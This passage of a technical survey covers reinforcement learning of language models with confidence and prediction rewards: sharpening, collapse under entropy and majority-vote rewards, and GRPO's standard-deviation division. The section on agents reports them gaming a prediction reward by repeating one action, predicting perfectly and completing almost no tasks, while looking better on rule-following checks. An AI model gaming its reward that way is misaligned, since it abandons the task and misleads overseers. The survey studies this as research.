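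In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more confident in its greedy answer without changing whether that answer was correct. In two runs, the greedy answer went from wrong to right. The sample with the highest reward in those runs was usually correct, even while the greedy answer was still wrong. In the remaining run, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong, and the greedy answer gradually went from right to wrong. He et al. call the general effect sharpening, because training moves probability toward outputs that the model already favored.

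A model can benefit from becoming more decisive even when it learns a wrong answer in training. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on two unseen problems. The models remained wrong about their own training problems, but their answers to the two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. Those two problems had also improved in earlier runs, so they are not a random sample.

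### How many problems does it take to collapse?

He and colleagues then varied the size of the training set from 32 to 16,384 problems, using majority voting and keeping the number of updates at 600, with 32 problems in each. Training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, but with 512 or more the reward rose while true performance fell. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, the model collapsed every time with 512 problems and never with 32.

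They propose that training on a small set of problems makes the model memorize a few answers without changing its general behavior. As evidence, they measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting one. After 600 steps it was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The difference is in the direction they propose, but a factor of two seems rather small to explain why one run stays stable and another collapses.

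The way GRPO computes advantages may also be part of the explanation. Once all the samples for a problem agree, their advantages are all zero. Over 600 updates, a model sees each problem 600 times if there are 32 of them, about 38 times if there are 512, and little more than once if there are 16,384. With 32 problems, He and colleagues saw the samples reach agreement quickly. A large set keeps bringing up questions on which the samples still disagree, so the reward keeps changing the model. The small runs may therefore be stable because learning has largely stopped, though He and colleagues did not test this separately.

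They did test a harder version of the small set, made up of 32 problems for which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and accounted for more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, the majority answers used in training were wrong on every problem. Accuracy on two sets of competition problems still improved, and the model did not collapse. The improvement cannot have come from learning the right answers to the training problems. It fits the view that early gains come largely from more consistent and readable answers.

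Training on a test itself also means training on a small set of problems. When a model was trained on the 40 problems of the AMC23 competition, its performance rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on a different competition. He and colleagues regard such training as a safe use of confidence rewards, and they think this explains why methods such as TTRL and RENT have concentrated on it.

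### The same rewards on programming problems

All of this concerns mathematics, where a final answer is usually short and easy to compare. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) tried confidence rewards on 6,753 programming problems. It used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to write long chains of reasoning from a larger model's outputs. The paper compared GRPO, which used test cases, with four rewards based on token probabilities: token entropy, average log-probability, self-certainty, and the average gap between the two most probable tokens. The training used no KL penalty.

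The early results were again good. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained with the token-entropy reward scored 16.6% at step 30, while GRPO took until step 100 to reach 15.4%. But scores under all four confidence rewards then leveled off or declined, and the score under self-certainty fell the furthest, to 9.3% by step 200. Someone would need test cases to know that the step-30 model was the best one.

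Between steps 10 and 100, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 under the four rewards, while answers with GRPO still averaged about 5,300. Under these four rewards, words associated with reasoning became less than half as frequent, and repetition increased at least seventeenfold from a very low level. Performance in mathematics also fell. With the reward for the gap between the top two tokens, the share of AIME 2024 competition problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts dropped from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105.

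The table compares how the rewards failed in the three studies that tested the most of them.

| Reward | Zhao and colleagues, mathematics | He and colleagues, mathematics | Jin and colleagues, programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | One repeated character, or a decline with longer answers | Repetition | Much shorter answers |
| Probability of the whole answer, or its logarithm | Much shorter answers | Very short answers | Not tested |
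| Average log-probability | Longer answers | Repetition | Much shorter answers |
| Self-certainty | Stable for two passes through the data | Gradual decline | Much shorter answers and the largest fall in score |
| Majority vote | Stable for 58 updates | Gradual decline | Not tested |

In the table, the rewards based on token entropy and average log-probability made answers longer or more repetitive in mathematics but much shorter in programming, so the formula alone does not determine how a model fails. The starting models may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues started with a model that already wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning, with many points where the next token was uncertain, so it could raise its average confidence by leaving reasoning out. A base model that writes shorter answers has less to cut and can raise its average by adding predictable text. The self-certainty results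 are harder to reconcile with the claim that this reward is especially robust, although the missing KL penalty may have contributed to the programming result.

The early gains might still help prepare a model for ordinary reinforcement learning, but the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for self-certainty in one training pass and for correct answers in the next. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with rewards for correct answers. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helped after entropy minimization, but entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily lowered scores. In programming, Jin and colleagues found no significant benefit from starting with a confidence reward. They recommend focusing on obtaining verifiable rewards, or using confidence only for the early steps.

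## Why does a confidence reward concentrate a model on a few outputs?

Models rewarded for confidence failed in different ways, from giving very short answers to repeating themselves endlessly, but their outputs nearly always became less varied. A single choice between two answers is enough to show why.

### A small lean grows

Suppose a model gives the first answer probability $p$ and the second $1-p$. Its logit is $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the model is undecided, positive when it leans toward the first answer, and negative when it leans toward the second. As $z$ rises, $p$ changes at the rate $p(1-p)$, and as $p$ rises, the entropy $H$ changes at the rate $-z$. Training that lowers the entropy therefore moves the logit along the gradient

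$$\frac{d(-H)}{dz} = z\,p(1-p).$$

An exactly undecided model has a gradient of zero and would stay undecided, but any slight preference produces a gradient that strengthens it, whether or not the preferred answer is correct. Near $z = 0$ the gradient is about $z/4$, so with a step size of 1, a logit of 0.1 becomes 0.125, then 0.156, and doubles about every three steps. The gradient is largest at a logit of 1.54, where $p$ is 0.82, and then shrinks as the model becomes certain.

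With more than two answers, the formula in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) implies that an answer's logit rises if its surprisal is below the current entropy and falls if it is above. For three answers with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.08 nats and the surprisals are 0.92, 1.05 and 1.39 nats, so the first two logits initially rise and the third falls. The first answer's logit rises faster than the second's, though, and the first answer eventually gets nearly all the probability.

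Gao and colleagues minimized entropy directly as a loss, so this gradient applies to their method. It is also the average policy gradient when the reward is the log-probability of the sampled answer:

$$p(1-p)\ln p-(1-p)\,p\ln(1-p)=z\,p(1-p).$$

A token-entropy reward works differently in reinforcement learning, where the trainer normally treats the reward as a fixed number. The entropy at each position is the same whichever token the model samples there, so on average it doesn't favor any of them. The reward can favor a token only if that token leads to text that is easier to predict.

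### Padding and skipping

A model can therefore lower its average entropy in two ways. It can write the same kind of text with less uncertainty at each token, or it can switch to different text where the next token is already easy to predict.

The second way is possible because uncertainty is spread very unevenly across tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of the tokens in a model's written reasoning have high entropy. It calls them "forking tokens" because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy.

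A solution of 200 tokens that averages 0.5 nats of entropy per token has 100 nats in total. If the model adds 1,800 repeated tokens at 0.01 nats each, the total rises to 118 nats, but the average over all 2,000 tokens drops to 0.059. To reach the same average only by sharpening its predictions, the model would have to change them much more. In a choice between two tokens, it would have to raise the probability of one of them from 80%, which gives an entropy of 0.5 nats, to about 99%, and do so throughout the solution.

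A model can produce high-confidence tokens by repeating itself. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), researchers gave a model a text that repeated one sentence about a cemetery, and the probability of each next word quickly approached its maximum. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes earlier work that also found that repetition reinforces itself. Once a model starts repeating itself, its entropy falls without any further change to its weights, so training can lower entropy just by making the model start repeating more often or stop less often.

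A model can also lower its average entropy by leaving text out. Suppose that 40 of the original 200 tokens are forks with 2.5 nats of entropy each and the rest have almost none. Skipping half of the forks lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.28 nats per token. Such skipping may partly explain the decline in words like "but" and "wait" that Zhang and colleagues reported. A model can pad or skip text without becoming more certain of its answer.

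### What a majority vote does to the odds

Padding does nothing for a majority-vote reward, which depends only on final answers. He and colleagues worked out how this reward changes a model. They start from the usual objective, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, which one can rewrite as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

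The policy $\pi$ appears on the right only in a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. He and colleagues apply this to one round of voting, with the current policy as the reference and the result of the vote held fixed. Every output that ends in the majority answer has a reward of 1, so its weight grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The other outputs keep their weights, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the majority answer had probability $p$, its new probability is

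$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

In other words, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or adds $1/\beta$ to its logit. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 0.40, with the remaining probability spread over several rivals, goes to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. (The increases compound because each round takes the latest policy as its reference; with a fixed one, *SIMIT* (2026) shows, repeating the exact update changes nothing after the first round.)

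He and colleagues prove that $p$ converges to 1 if the majority answer stays the same from round to round and every round raises its probability. In the limit, a model trained with majority voting gives only the majority answer, but the different ways of reaching it keep their original proportions, so the wording of its solutions still varies.

The theorem also states that convergence is geometric with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, meaning that the remaining probability, $1-p$, shrinks by this factor in each round. The proof in the appendix establishes less. Real training takes a gradient step that covers only a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to $\pi^*$, and the factor is then

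$$1-\eta\,(1-e^{-1/\beta}),$$

which equals $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if every update goes all the way. Even then, the process approaches this rate only as $p$ nears 1. The table continues the example with $\beta=1$, for which $e^{-1/\beta}$ is 0.37.

| Round | $p$ with full updates | Factor by which $1-p$ shrank | $p$ when each update covers a tenth of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
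| 1 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

(One inequality in the appendix has the error shrinking at least as fast as the limiting rate, which is the wrong way round, as the third column shows. The convergence itself survives this.)

The second assumption also needs to be stronger than it is in the main text. A probability that rises in every round could go from 0.50 to 0.55 to 0.575 and so on, without ever passing 0.60. The proof therefore requires $\eta$ to stay above some fixed positive number. Since He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default training runs, $\beta$ has no obvious value there, so the theorem is more informative about where training is heading than about how quickly it gets there.

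They extend the argument to other confidence rewards in a proof sketch that assumes a more probable output always earns a higher reward. This holds when the reward is the probability of the whole answer, but not when it is an average over tokens, as the padded solution shows. If token surprisals match the entropies given earlier, the 200-token solution is $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, times as probable as the padded 2,000-token one, yet the padded one has the higher average log-probability, −0.059 against −0.5. He and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption also fails for self-certainty. For averaged rewards, the sketch therefore accounts for sharpening but not for the move to more predictable text.

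### Which answer takes over

The assumption that the majority answer stays the same is more doubtful. He and colleagues tested it on four problems with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples, reached at least 98.5% after 50 steps, and never changed. But their ordinary training runs used only eight samples per vote. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, a vote among eight samples picks the less likely answer 39% of the time, with ties broken at random. With 1,024 samples, this happens less than once in a thousand votes.

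Adding samples to a majority vote makes the result more stable but not more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that extra samples cannot correct the vote when the model's most probable answer is wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already argued that training on the majority vote drives the most probable answer to certainty, whether or not it is right. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves this without assuming a stable majority, but the proof replaces each vote's outcome with its average over all possible samples, so it ignores random variation between votes.

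In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how luck affects which answer wins in three language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions per model, and in most runs trained on one question at a time until one answer letter reached a probability of 95%. When two letters start out close, a few early votes can put either one ahead, and the reward then widens the lead. The outcome is usually settled long before the model looks certain. In the runs that continued past 95%, none of the 1,792 decided questions changed its answer.

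Which letter wins depends on how updates to one letter affect the others, as well as on the starting probabilities. All ten letters depend on the same network weights, so an update that makes a trailing letter less likely also shifts the gap between the two leaders. The leader that has more in common with the trailing letters becomes less likely along with them. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate the votes. Their simulations predicted the winning letter better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. When they ignored the side effects, they had to assume training steps 12 to 40 times as large to match the results.

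So the initial favorite usually wins, but a close runner-up has a real chance of overtaking it. This can help when the favorite is wrong and the runner-up is right, as was the case on 113 of the 500 questions for the smaller Qwen2.5 model.

### Why a larger training set can be worse

He and colleagues saw stable training with 32 or 128 problems but collapse with 512 or more. A model can also end up giving the same answer to unrelated problems. Sharpening one problem at a time cannot explain either result. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that both happen because the problems share parameters.

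Ding's model has $N$ problems, each with two possible answers, + and −. The logit of problem $i$ is

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Each problem $i$ has its own number $u_i$, and all the problems share a direction $v$. The coupling $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects them. In a language model, $v$ might be a preference for a certain format, for short answers, or for a particular number.

The reward comes from a majority vote among three samples. If one sample is +, the vote agrees with it unless both of the others are −, so it earns the reward with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. A − sample earns it with probability $1-p^2$. With the reward itself as the advantage, the average push on the logit, which Ding calls the drift, is

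$$F=p(1-p)\big[(1-(1-p)^2)-(1-p^2)\big]=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This resembles the entropy gradient, with $2p-1$ in place of $z$. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely, points toward the more likely answer otherwise, and fades as the model becomes certain. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that for two answers and any odd number of votes, the drift always points toward the more likely answer when the trainer divides advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

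Suppose half the problems lean toward + with a logit of 0.5 and half lean toward − with a logit of −0.5. Their pushes on the shared direction cancel. But sampling noise will eventually shift every logit slightly, say by 0.1 toward +. The first group is then at 0.6 and pushes toward + with a drift of 0.067, while the second is at −0.4 and pushes toward − with a drift of 0.047. The average push is 0.010 toward +, which increases the original shift.

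When the model is more confident, the same shift shrinks. If the logits start at 2 and −2, the shift moves the first group to 2.1, where the drift is weaker, and the second to −1.9, where it is stronger. The average push is then 0.004 toward −, which opposes the shift. The drift is largest at $|z|=\ln(2+\sqrt3)\approx1.32$, where the favored answer has a probability of 79%. A common shift grows if the problems are below that point and shrinks if they are above it.

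The problems don't stay in this unstable window forever, because each one is also sharpening toward its own answer. Whether the model collapses depends on which process is faster. Each $u_i$ changes only when its own problem comes up, so its average progress per update is proportional to $1/N$. The shared direction changes with every problem, and its growth per update doesn't depend on $N$. If $a$ is the size of the logits and $w$ the common shift, dividing one rate by the other gives

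$$\frac{d\ln w}{da}=\lambda^2N\,\frac{F'(a)}{F(a)}.$$

Adding this up from the initial confidence $a_0$ to the edge of the window gives the logarithm of the total amplification:

$$\Lambda=\lambda^2N\,G,\qquad G=\ln\frac{F(1.32)}{F(a_0)}.$$

A larger training set keeps the problems undecided for longer, so the common shift has more time to grow. If it becomes large enough to overturn the minority's answers, every problem ends up with the same one. Ding's simulations put the threshold at $\Lambda\approx2.6$, which means that a random shift has to grow about thirteenfold. The critical number of problems is therefore

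$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2G}.$$

With an initial confidence of 0.5, the drift starts at 0.0576 and peaks at 0.0962, so $G$ is 0.514. With a coupling of 0.2, the formula gives a critical number of $2.6/(0.04\times0.514)$, or about 126 problems, compared with about 100 in the simulations. With a coupling of 0.1, the formula gives about 506, compared with 536 in the simulations.

These numbers are close to the sizes at which He and colleagues saw the change, but the match is weak evidence for the theory because Ding chose the couplings instead of measuring them in the model He and colleagues trained. The theory does fit the collapse on the largest sets, where the model saw each problem only about once. That collapse makes sense if the growth of a shared direction depends on the number of updates and not on repeated visits to a problem.

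Ding's model also makes more precise the suggestion that small sets of problems are stable because the samples soon agree and learning stops. In Ding's model, a small set is safe because the language model becomes confident in its answer to each problem before a shift shared across the problems can overturn any of those answers.

### Simulations and a small Transformer

Ding's simulations used real sampling and voting. At the start, the majority was right on 80% of the problems, and each of the two possible answers was correct for half of them. In runs that collapsed, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so the majority-vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%. Increasing the number of problems three- to fourfold was enough to move from no collapse to certain collapse. Near the threshold, identical runs might or might not collapse, depending on noise in the first hundred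 or so passes through the data.

The other predictions also held. As the coupling rose from 0.035 to 0.28, the critical number fell from 5,750 problems to 60. Replacing the plain reward with GRPO's advantages hardly changed the critical number, and going from 3 to 16 samples per vote roughly tripled it. When all the problems started above the edge of the window, none of their answers changed, even with 16,000 problems or ten times as much training.

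The model still collapsed when only 30% of the problems were undecided, but not until the set reached about 14,700 problems. This critical number was higher with another kind of coupling, in which making one problem more confident also made the others more confident in their own answers, as happens when a network generalizes. With enough of this coupling, the model did not collapse at any tested size.

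A real network has no single known coupling, so Ding also trained small Transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. They first learned from labeled examples until they were right 82% to 92% of the time, then trained on their own majority votes.

To test the role of the shared direction, Ding built a version of the network without one. It processes the digits twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts the second result from the first, so anything that pushes all answers the same way cancels out. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added back a shared bias with an effect at least as strong as the network's ordinary response to training on a problem, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse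 in these networks.

The ordinary version, which has its own shared direction, behaved much like the language models. One such network did not collapse in any of six runs with 16 problems, but collapsed in all six with 512 or more. Collapse also became more common when Ding raised the sampling temperature, which makes the model less confident.

But the theory was poor at predicting how often runs would collapse. When Ding ran the simulation with the couplings measured in each network before this training, the predicted probability of collapse averaged 0.46, but 71% of the runs collapsed. Ding also used the simulation to predict whether most runs would collapse for each combination of network and training-set size. These predictions were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The simulation was better at ranking the cases by risk, mainly because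 it correctly predicted that the networks without a shared direction were safe.

Nearly all the errors were networks that collapsed when the simulation predicted they would be stable. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, even though almost none of its problems started in the unstable window and the theory predicted practically no amplification. These errors occur partly because the couplings change as a network learns, and in some networks the protective coupling faded within the first pass through the data. But the couplings hardly changed in the ordinary networks, so the errors there must have another cause. Ding suggests that these networks have several shared directions, including some that move many answers together without making them all the same.

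Ding did not test pretrained language models, but Hwang and colleagues trained them on up to 64 questions at once and found that sharing parameters changed the outcomes. In sets of 64, the initial favorite won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% when the model trained on each question separately. Questions that settled early kept pushing the others toward the letters that had won. The models did not collapse onto a single letter, but how often they chose each letter rose or fell much as the measured couplings had predicted.

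## What happens to language-model agents that are rewarded for predicting what they see next?

A language model acting as an agent has some control over what it sees next, unlike the models in the previous experiments. Wang rewarded such agents for predicting their next observation. When trained with the usual form of GRPO, they learned to predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks.

### The experiment

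Most runs used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the garbage can. The agent reads a description of its surroundings and has up to 50 actions to finish. It earns 10 points for success and nothing for failure, and loses 0.1 for each invalid action.

The agent also earned a reward at each step for the change in its written prediction's score since the previous step, weighted by 0.1. Over an episode, these changes add up to roughly the final score minus the initial one, so the agent can gain only about 0.1 from them, compared with 10 for finishing the task. The well-known theorem that rewards of this form leave the best policy unchanged does not apply here, because it assumes a score that does not depend on the policy, and this score depends on how well the agent predicts.

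The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some runs used WebShop, a simulated shopping site with either 1,000 or 1.18 million products, and others used a synthetic world of rooms and devices with hidden rules. The study has 74 runs, a few of which were unfinished when Wang stopped collecting results. Wang registered predictions by publishing cryptographic digests of them before the runs ended.

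Each run lasted 150 steps, with four attempts at each of eight tasks per step. This is a quarter of the usual amount of training for ALFWorld, so the scores are well below published ones and are useful mainly for comparing the runs with each other. There are two kinds of score: the training-time score, which averages the last six checks during training, each on 32 games, and the final evaluation, which tests the finished model on 140 games. They can differ considerably. The 8B model trained without a prediction reward had a training-time score of 32.8% and scored 45.0% in the final evaluation.

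### Perfect prediction and no success

Eleven runs in ALFWorld and WebShop kept the prediction reward throughout and used standard GRPO normalization, and all eleven collapsed. The table shows the main ALFWorld run for each model.

| Model | Training-time score without the prediction reward | Best check with it | First check with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20.9% | 18.8% at step 15 | Step 30 |
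| 4B | 49.5% | 34.4% at step 25 | Step 85 |
| 8B | 32.8% | 40.6% at step 20 | Step 65 |

By the end, all three models predicted with an accuracy of 1.0, used all 50 actions in every game and completed almost nothing. The 8B model collapsed before the 4B one, perhaps because it learned faster how to be predictable. Wang had predicted that the weakest model would collapse first and the strongest last.

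Wang replayed 12 games with the collapsed 1.7B model and compared it with a healthy model of the same size. The collapsed model visited an average of 1.25 locations per game, compared with 4.6 for the healthy one, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made almost no invalid moves, so someone who checked only whether the models followed the rules and predicted well would have preferred it.

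The collapsed agents were not especially certain of their own outputs. Policy entropy fell as the agents approached collapse but rose again afterwards, while their behavior stayed the same. Their wording apparently varied more than their actions did. Low entropy alone was a poor warning sign because it also appeared in some successful runs. A rule that also required near-perfect predictions and near-maximal game length detected three later collapses 13 to 73 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

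In WebShop, the prediction reward lowered the training-time score from the baseline's 60.4% to 1.0% with the small catalog, and from 29.2% to 0.5% with the large one. The agent made no progress with the small catalog, but with the large one it kept up with the baseline for about 60 steps before failing. The synthetic world was too hard to show a comparable collapse. The 1.7B agent reached 99% prediction accuracy there within about 20 steps, but its success rate stayed near that of an agent acting at random.

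### Why a weight of 0.1 was not small

The prediction reward is tiny next to the task reward. But if all the attempts in a group fail, their task rewards are identical and drop out of the comparison. Only differences in the prediction reward remain, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them up to the size that differences in the task reward usually have.

Suppose four failed attempts have prediction scores $s$ of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1, their returns are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02.

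| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with a weight of 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Advantage | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Return with a weight of 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Advantage | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |

The smaller weight changes nothing, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike:

$$A_i=\frac{\lambda s_i-\lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s}=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}.$$

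Here $\bar s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four scores. The weight would matter only if the returns were nearly as small as the $10^{-6}$ constant in the denominator.

If the first attempt had succeeded, its return would be 10.08 and the four advantages would be 1.73, −0.57, −0.58 and −0.58, so the prediction scores would make almost no difference. The problem therefore starts in groups where every attempt fails. Training on those groups makes the agent more predictable, a predictable agent succeeds less often, and so more groups fail completely. If each of four attempts succeeds 35% of the time, all four fail in about 18% of groups. If each succeeds 10% of the time, all four fail in about 66%. In one of Wang's runs, with eight attempts per group, the share of groups that failed completely rose from between 50% and 60% to 100% and stayed there.

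In the real calculation, the framework pooled every step of the four attempts, up to 200 numbers, so a single step could get an advantage far beyond the example's 1.34. Wang measured values of 5 to 9 in either direction, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Also unlike in the example, the penalty for invalid actions varies within failed groups, so the weight cancels exactly only where there are no invalid actions. Still, reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 left the largest advantages at about 7, and the run collapsed anyway. The penalty alone can't explain the collapse, because every baseline run had the same penalty.

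WebShop's task reward gives partial credit, so no group consists entirely of outright failures. The prediction reward can still dominate whenever the attempts in a group earn similar task scores.

### Which changes prevented the collapse

Wang then changed one part of the training at a time. The table shows the 4B model's results in ALFWorld as percentages, each from one random seed. "Centering only" means subtracting the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation.

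| Training | Training-time score | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Standard GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Centering only, with the prediction reward | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Centering only, no prediction reward | 52.6 | 57.9 |
| All-fail groups dropped | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| Prediction reward normalized separately, then capped | 31.2 | 27.9 |
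| Prediction reward withdrawn early | 40.1 | – |
| Prediction reward withdrawn late | 0.0 | – |
| Random noise instead of the prediction reward | 23.4 | – |

Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse, and the agent then did at least as well without the prediction reward as with it. Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse. Wang calls this a partial rescue because the training-time score is ten points below the baseline, but the gap in the final evaluation is only two points.

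Withdrawing the prediction reward helped only if it was done early enough. When the reward's weight declined to zero over the whole run, the agent began to fail around step 57, with the weight still at 0.068, and did not recover in the last 30 or so steps, when the reward was almost gone. When the weight followed the same schedule but reached zero during the early period of rising scores, the agent did not collapse. In another test, Wang took an agent that had collapsed 70 steps earlier, removed the division and trained it for 50 more steps. It failed every game in all 11 checks. An agent that never succeeds and always predicts correctly gets the same reward on every attempt, so it cannot learn which attempts were better.

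The noise run used random numbers that varied as much as the prediction scores but that the agent could not influence. They did a lot of damage but did not cause the permanent failure. The agent apparently fails permanently only if it can raise its reward by behaving badly.

Results from other algorithms also suggest that dividing by the group's standard deviation causes the collapse. A variant of GRPO that compares individual steps but keeps this division collapsed. RLOO, which does not divide, did not collapse, though it scored 40.6% with the prediction reward and 44.8% without it. PPO, which estimates advantages with a second network, did not collapse either, nor did a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

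Most of these results come from single runs, and several were scored only during training. They also share one software framework, one family of models and one kind of prediction reward. The reduced training budget may also matter, because agents that often fail produce the groups that cause the problem. Wang did not test the prediction reward with full-length training, where more frequent success might prevent the problem.

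Rewarding prediction may have helped in one case. In the synthetic world, Wang used centering only, without ordinary GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and chose which features of the world the agent had to predict. When those features carried about half of the information about its state, the agent succeeded in 34.3% of games, compared with 10.7% for ordinary GRPO. Part of that gain may come from removing the division.

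### A rule for dangerous rewards

Wang proposes, more generally, that an extra reward is dangerous if it keeps varying within groups while most groups fail, because the division amplifies that variation for as long as it lasts. A reward that soon becomes the same for every attempt should be harmless.

One agent was rewarded for the confidence it reported. Its reported confidence reached the maximum almost immediately, so all its attempts earned the same bonus, and it did not collapse. Its score during training matched the baseline, but it scored 38.6% in the final evaluation, somewhat below the 44.1% average of three baseline runs.

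Two other rewards did not behave as Wang had predicted. One rewarded improvements in prediction accuracy, and Wang expected it to stop varying once the agent had mastered the task. Accuracy stalled at 92%, the reward kept fluctuating, and the agent scored 32.1% in the final evaluation. The other rewarded recall of earlier observations. Recall also improved more slowly than expected, but the agent's final score matched the baseline's. Wang revised the criterion to cover the reward's variation throughout training, not only at the end, and added the condition that the agent must be able to control the reward.

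Both of these rewards met the revised conditions, yet neither agent got permanently stuck. Wang suggests that a full collapse also requires some useless behavior that earns the maximum reward, as repeating one action does when an agent is rewarded for prediction. The conditions are therefore better at identifying risky rewards than at predicting which runs will collapse.

### The same division with other rewards

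Dividing by a small standard deviation can magnify trivial differences in any reward, not just a reward for prediction. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) had already described this in image generation, calling the result an "illusory advantage". Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested it on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A correct answer earned 1 point and every answer lost up to 0.3 points for length, so among wrong answers the shortest scored best. Over 40 steps of ordinary GRPO, accuracy fell from about 71.5% to an average of 8.0% across four runs, and the answers shrank to a few tokens. Dropping groups whose answers were all right or all wrong gave an accuracy of 75.4%. Subtracting the group's mean score without dividing by the standard deviation gave 71.8% in a single run.

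Yu also shows that a safeguard against this problem can easily fail. Some training software drops groups of answers whose rewards are all equal, which works if the reward depends only on whether an answer is right. But the length penalty gives wrong answers slightly different rewards, so the software keeps groups in which every answer is wrong. With this safeguard and the length penalty, accuracy ended at 4.0%.

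When Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, the model did not collapse within 40 steps. A padded answer still has room to be correct, unlike one cut to a single token. In failed groups, the division determines how strongly a side reward pushes the model toward the behavior that reward favors.

The amplification can be useful when the side reward encourages progress on the task. *Tev* (2026) rewards agents for partial progress in long simulated tasks, including a warehouse task where all 192 sampled attempts failed. The model would have learned nothing from those attempts if it had been rewarded only for complete success. *Tev* cites Wang's result and argues that its reward is safe because it measures exact progress toward the goal.

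Ge, Liang and Yin (2026) defend the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They show that it adapts the size of the updates to each prompt, and prove that this speeds up learning under mild conditions. At 7 billion parameters, however, they found no statistically clear difference between the normalization schemes. Their argument is hardest to apply when the differences within a group are unrelated to the task. The division can also cause problems when outcomes are partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to give probabilities for the results of experiments and found that GRPO made them overconfident, and that removing the division fixed this.

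### When the agent predicts but does not choose

Rewarding prediction under standard GRPO sometimes improves an agent's performance. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), such a reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. After further training on task success, the model reached 87.9%, compared with 81.0% for a model trained on task success alone.

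The main difference is probably that this agent gathered its experience before training began. The trainer then showed it a recorded situation and action, and rewarded it for predicting what had followed. Because the actions were already fixed, the agent could learn to predict better, but it could not make its observations easier to predict by staying in one place. Another difference, according to Wang, is that the reward depended on how good each prediction was, not on the change since the previous step.

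But better prediction may not be why the agent got better at its tasks. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, repeated this kind of training with the same base model and added two controls. One rewarded predictions for matching an observation from some other moment, and the other assigned rewards by coin flip.

| Training | Correct predictions (%) | Success in a single attempt (%) |
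|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| True next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Observation from another moment | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Coin flips | 52.8 | 30.4 |

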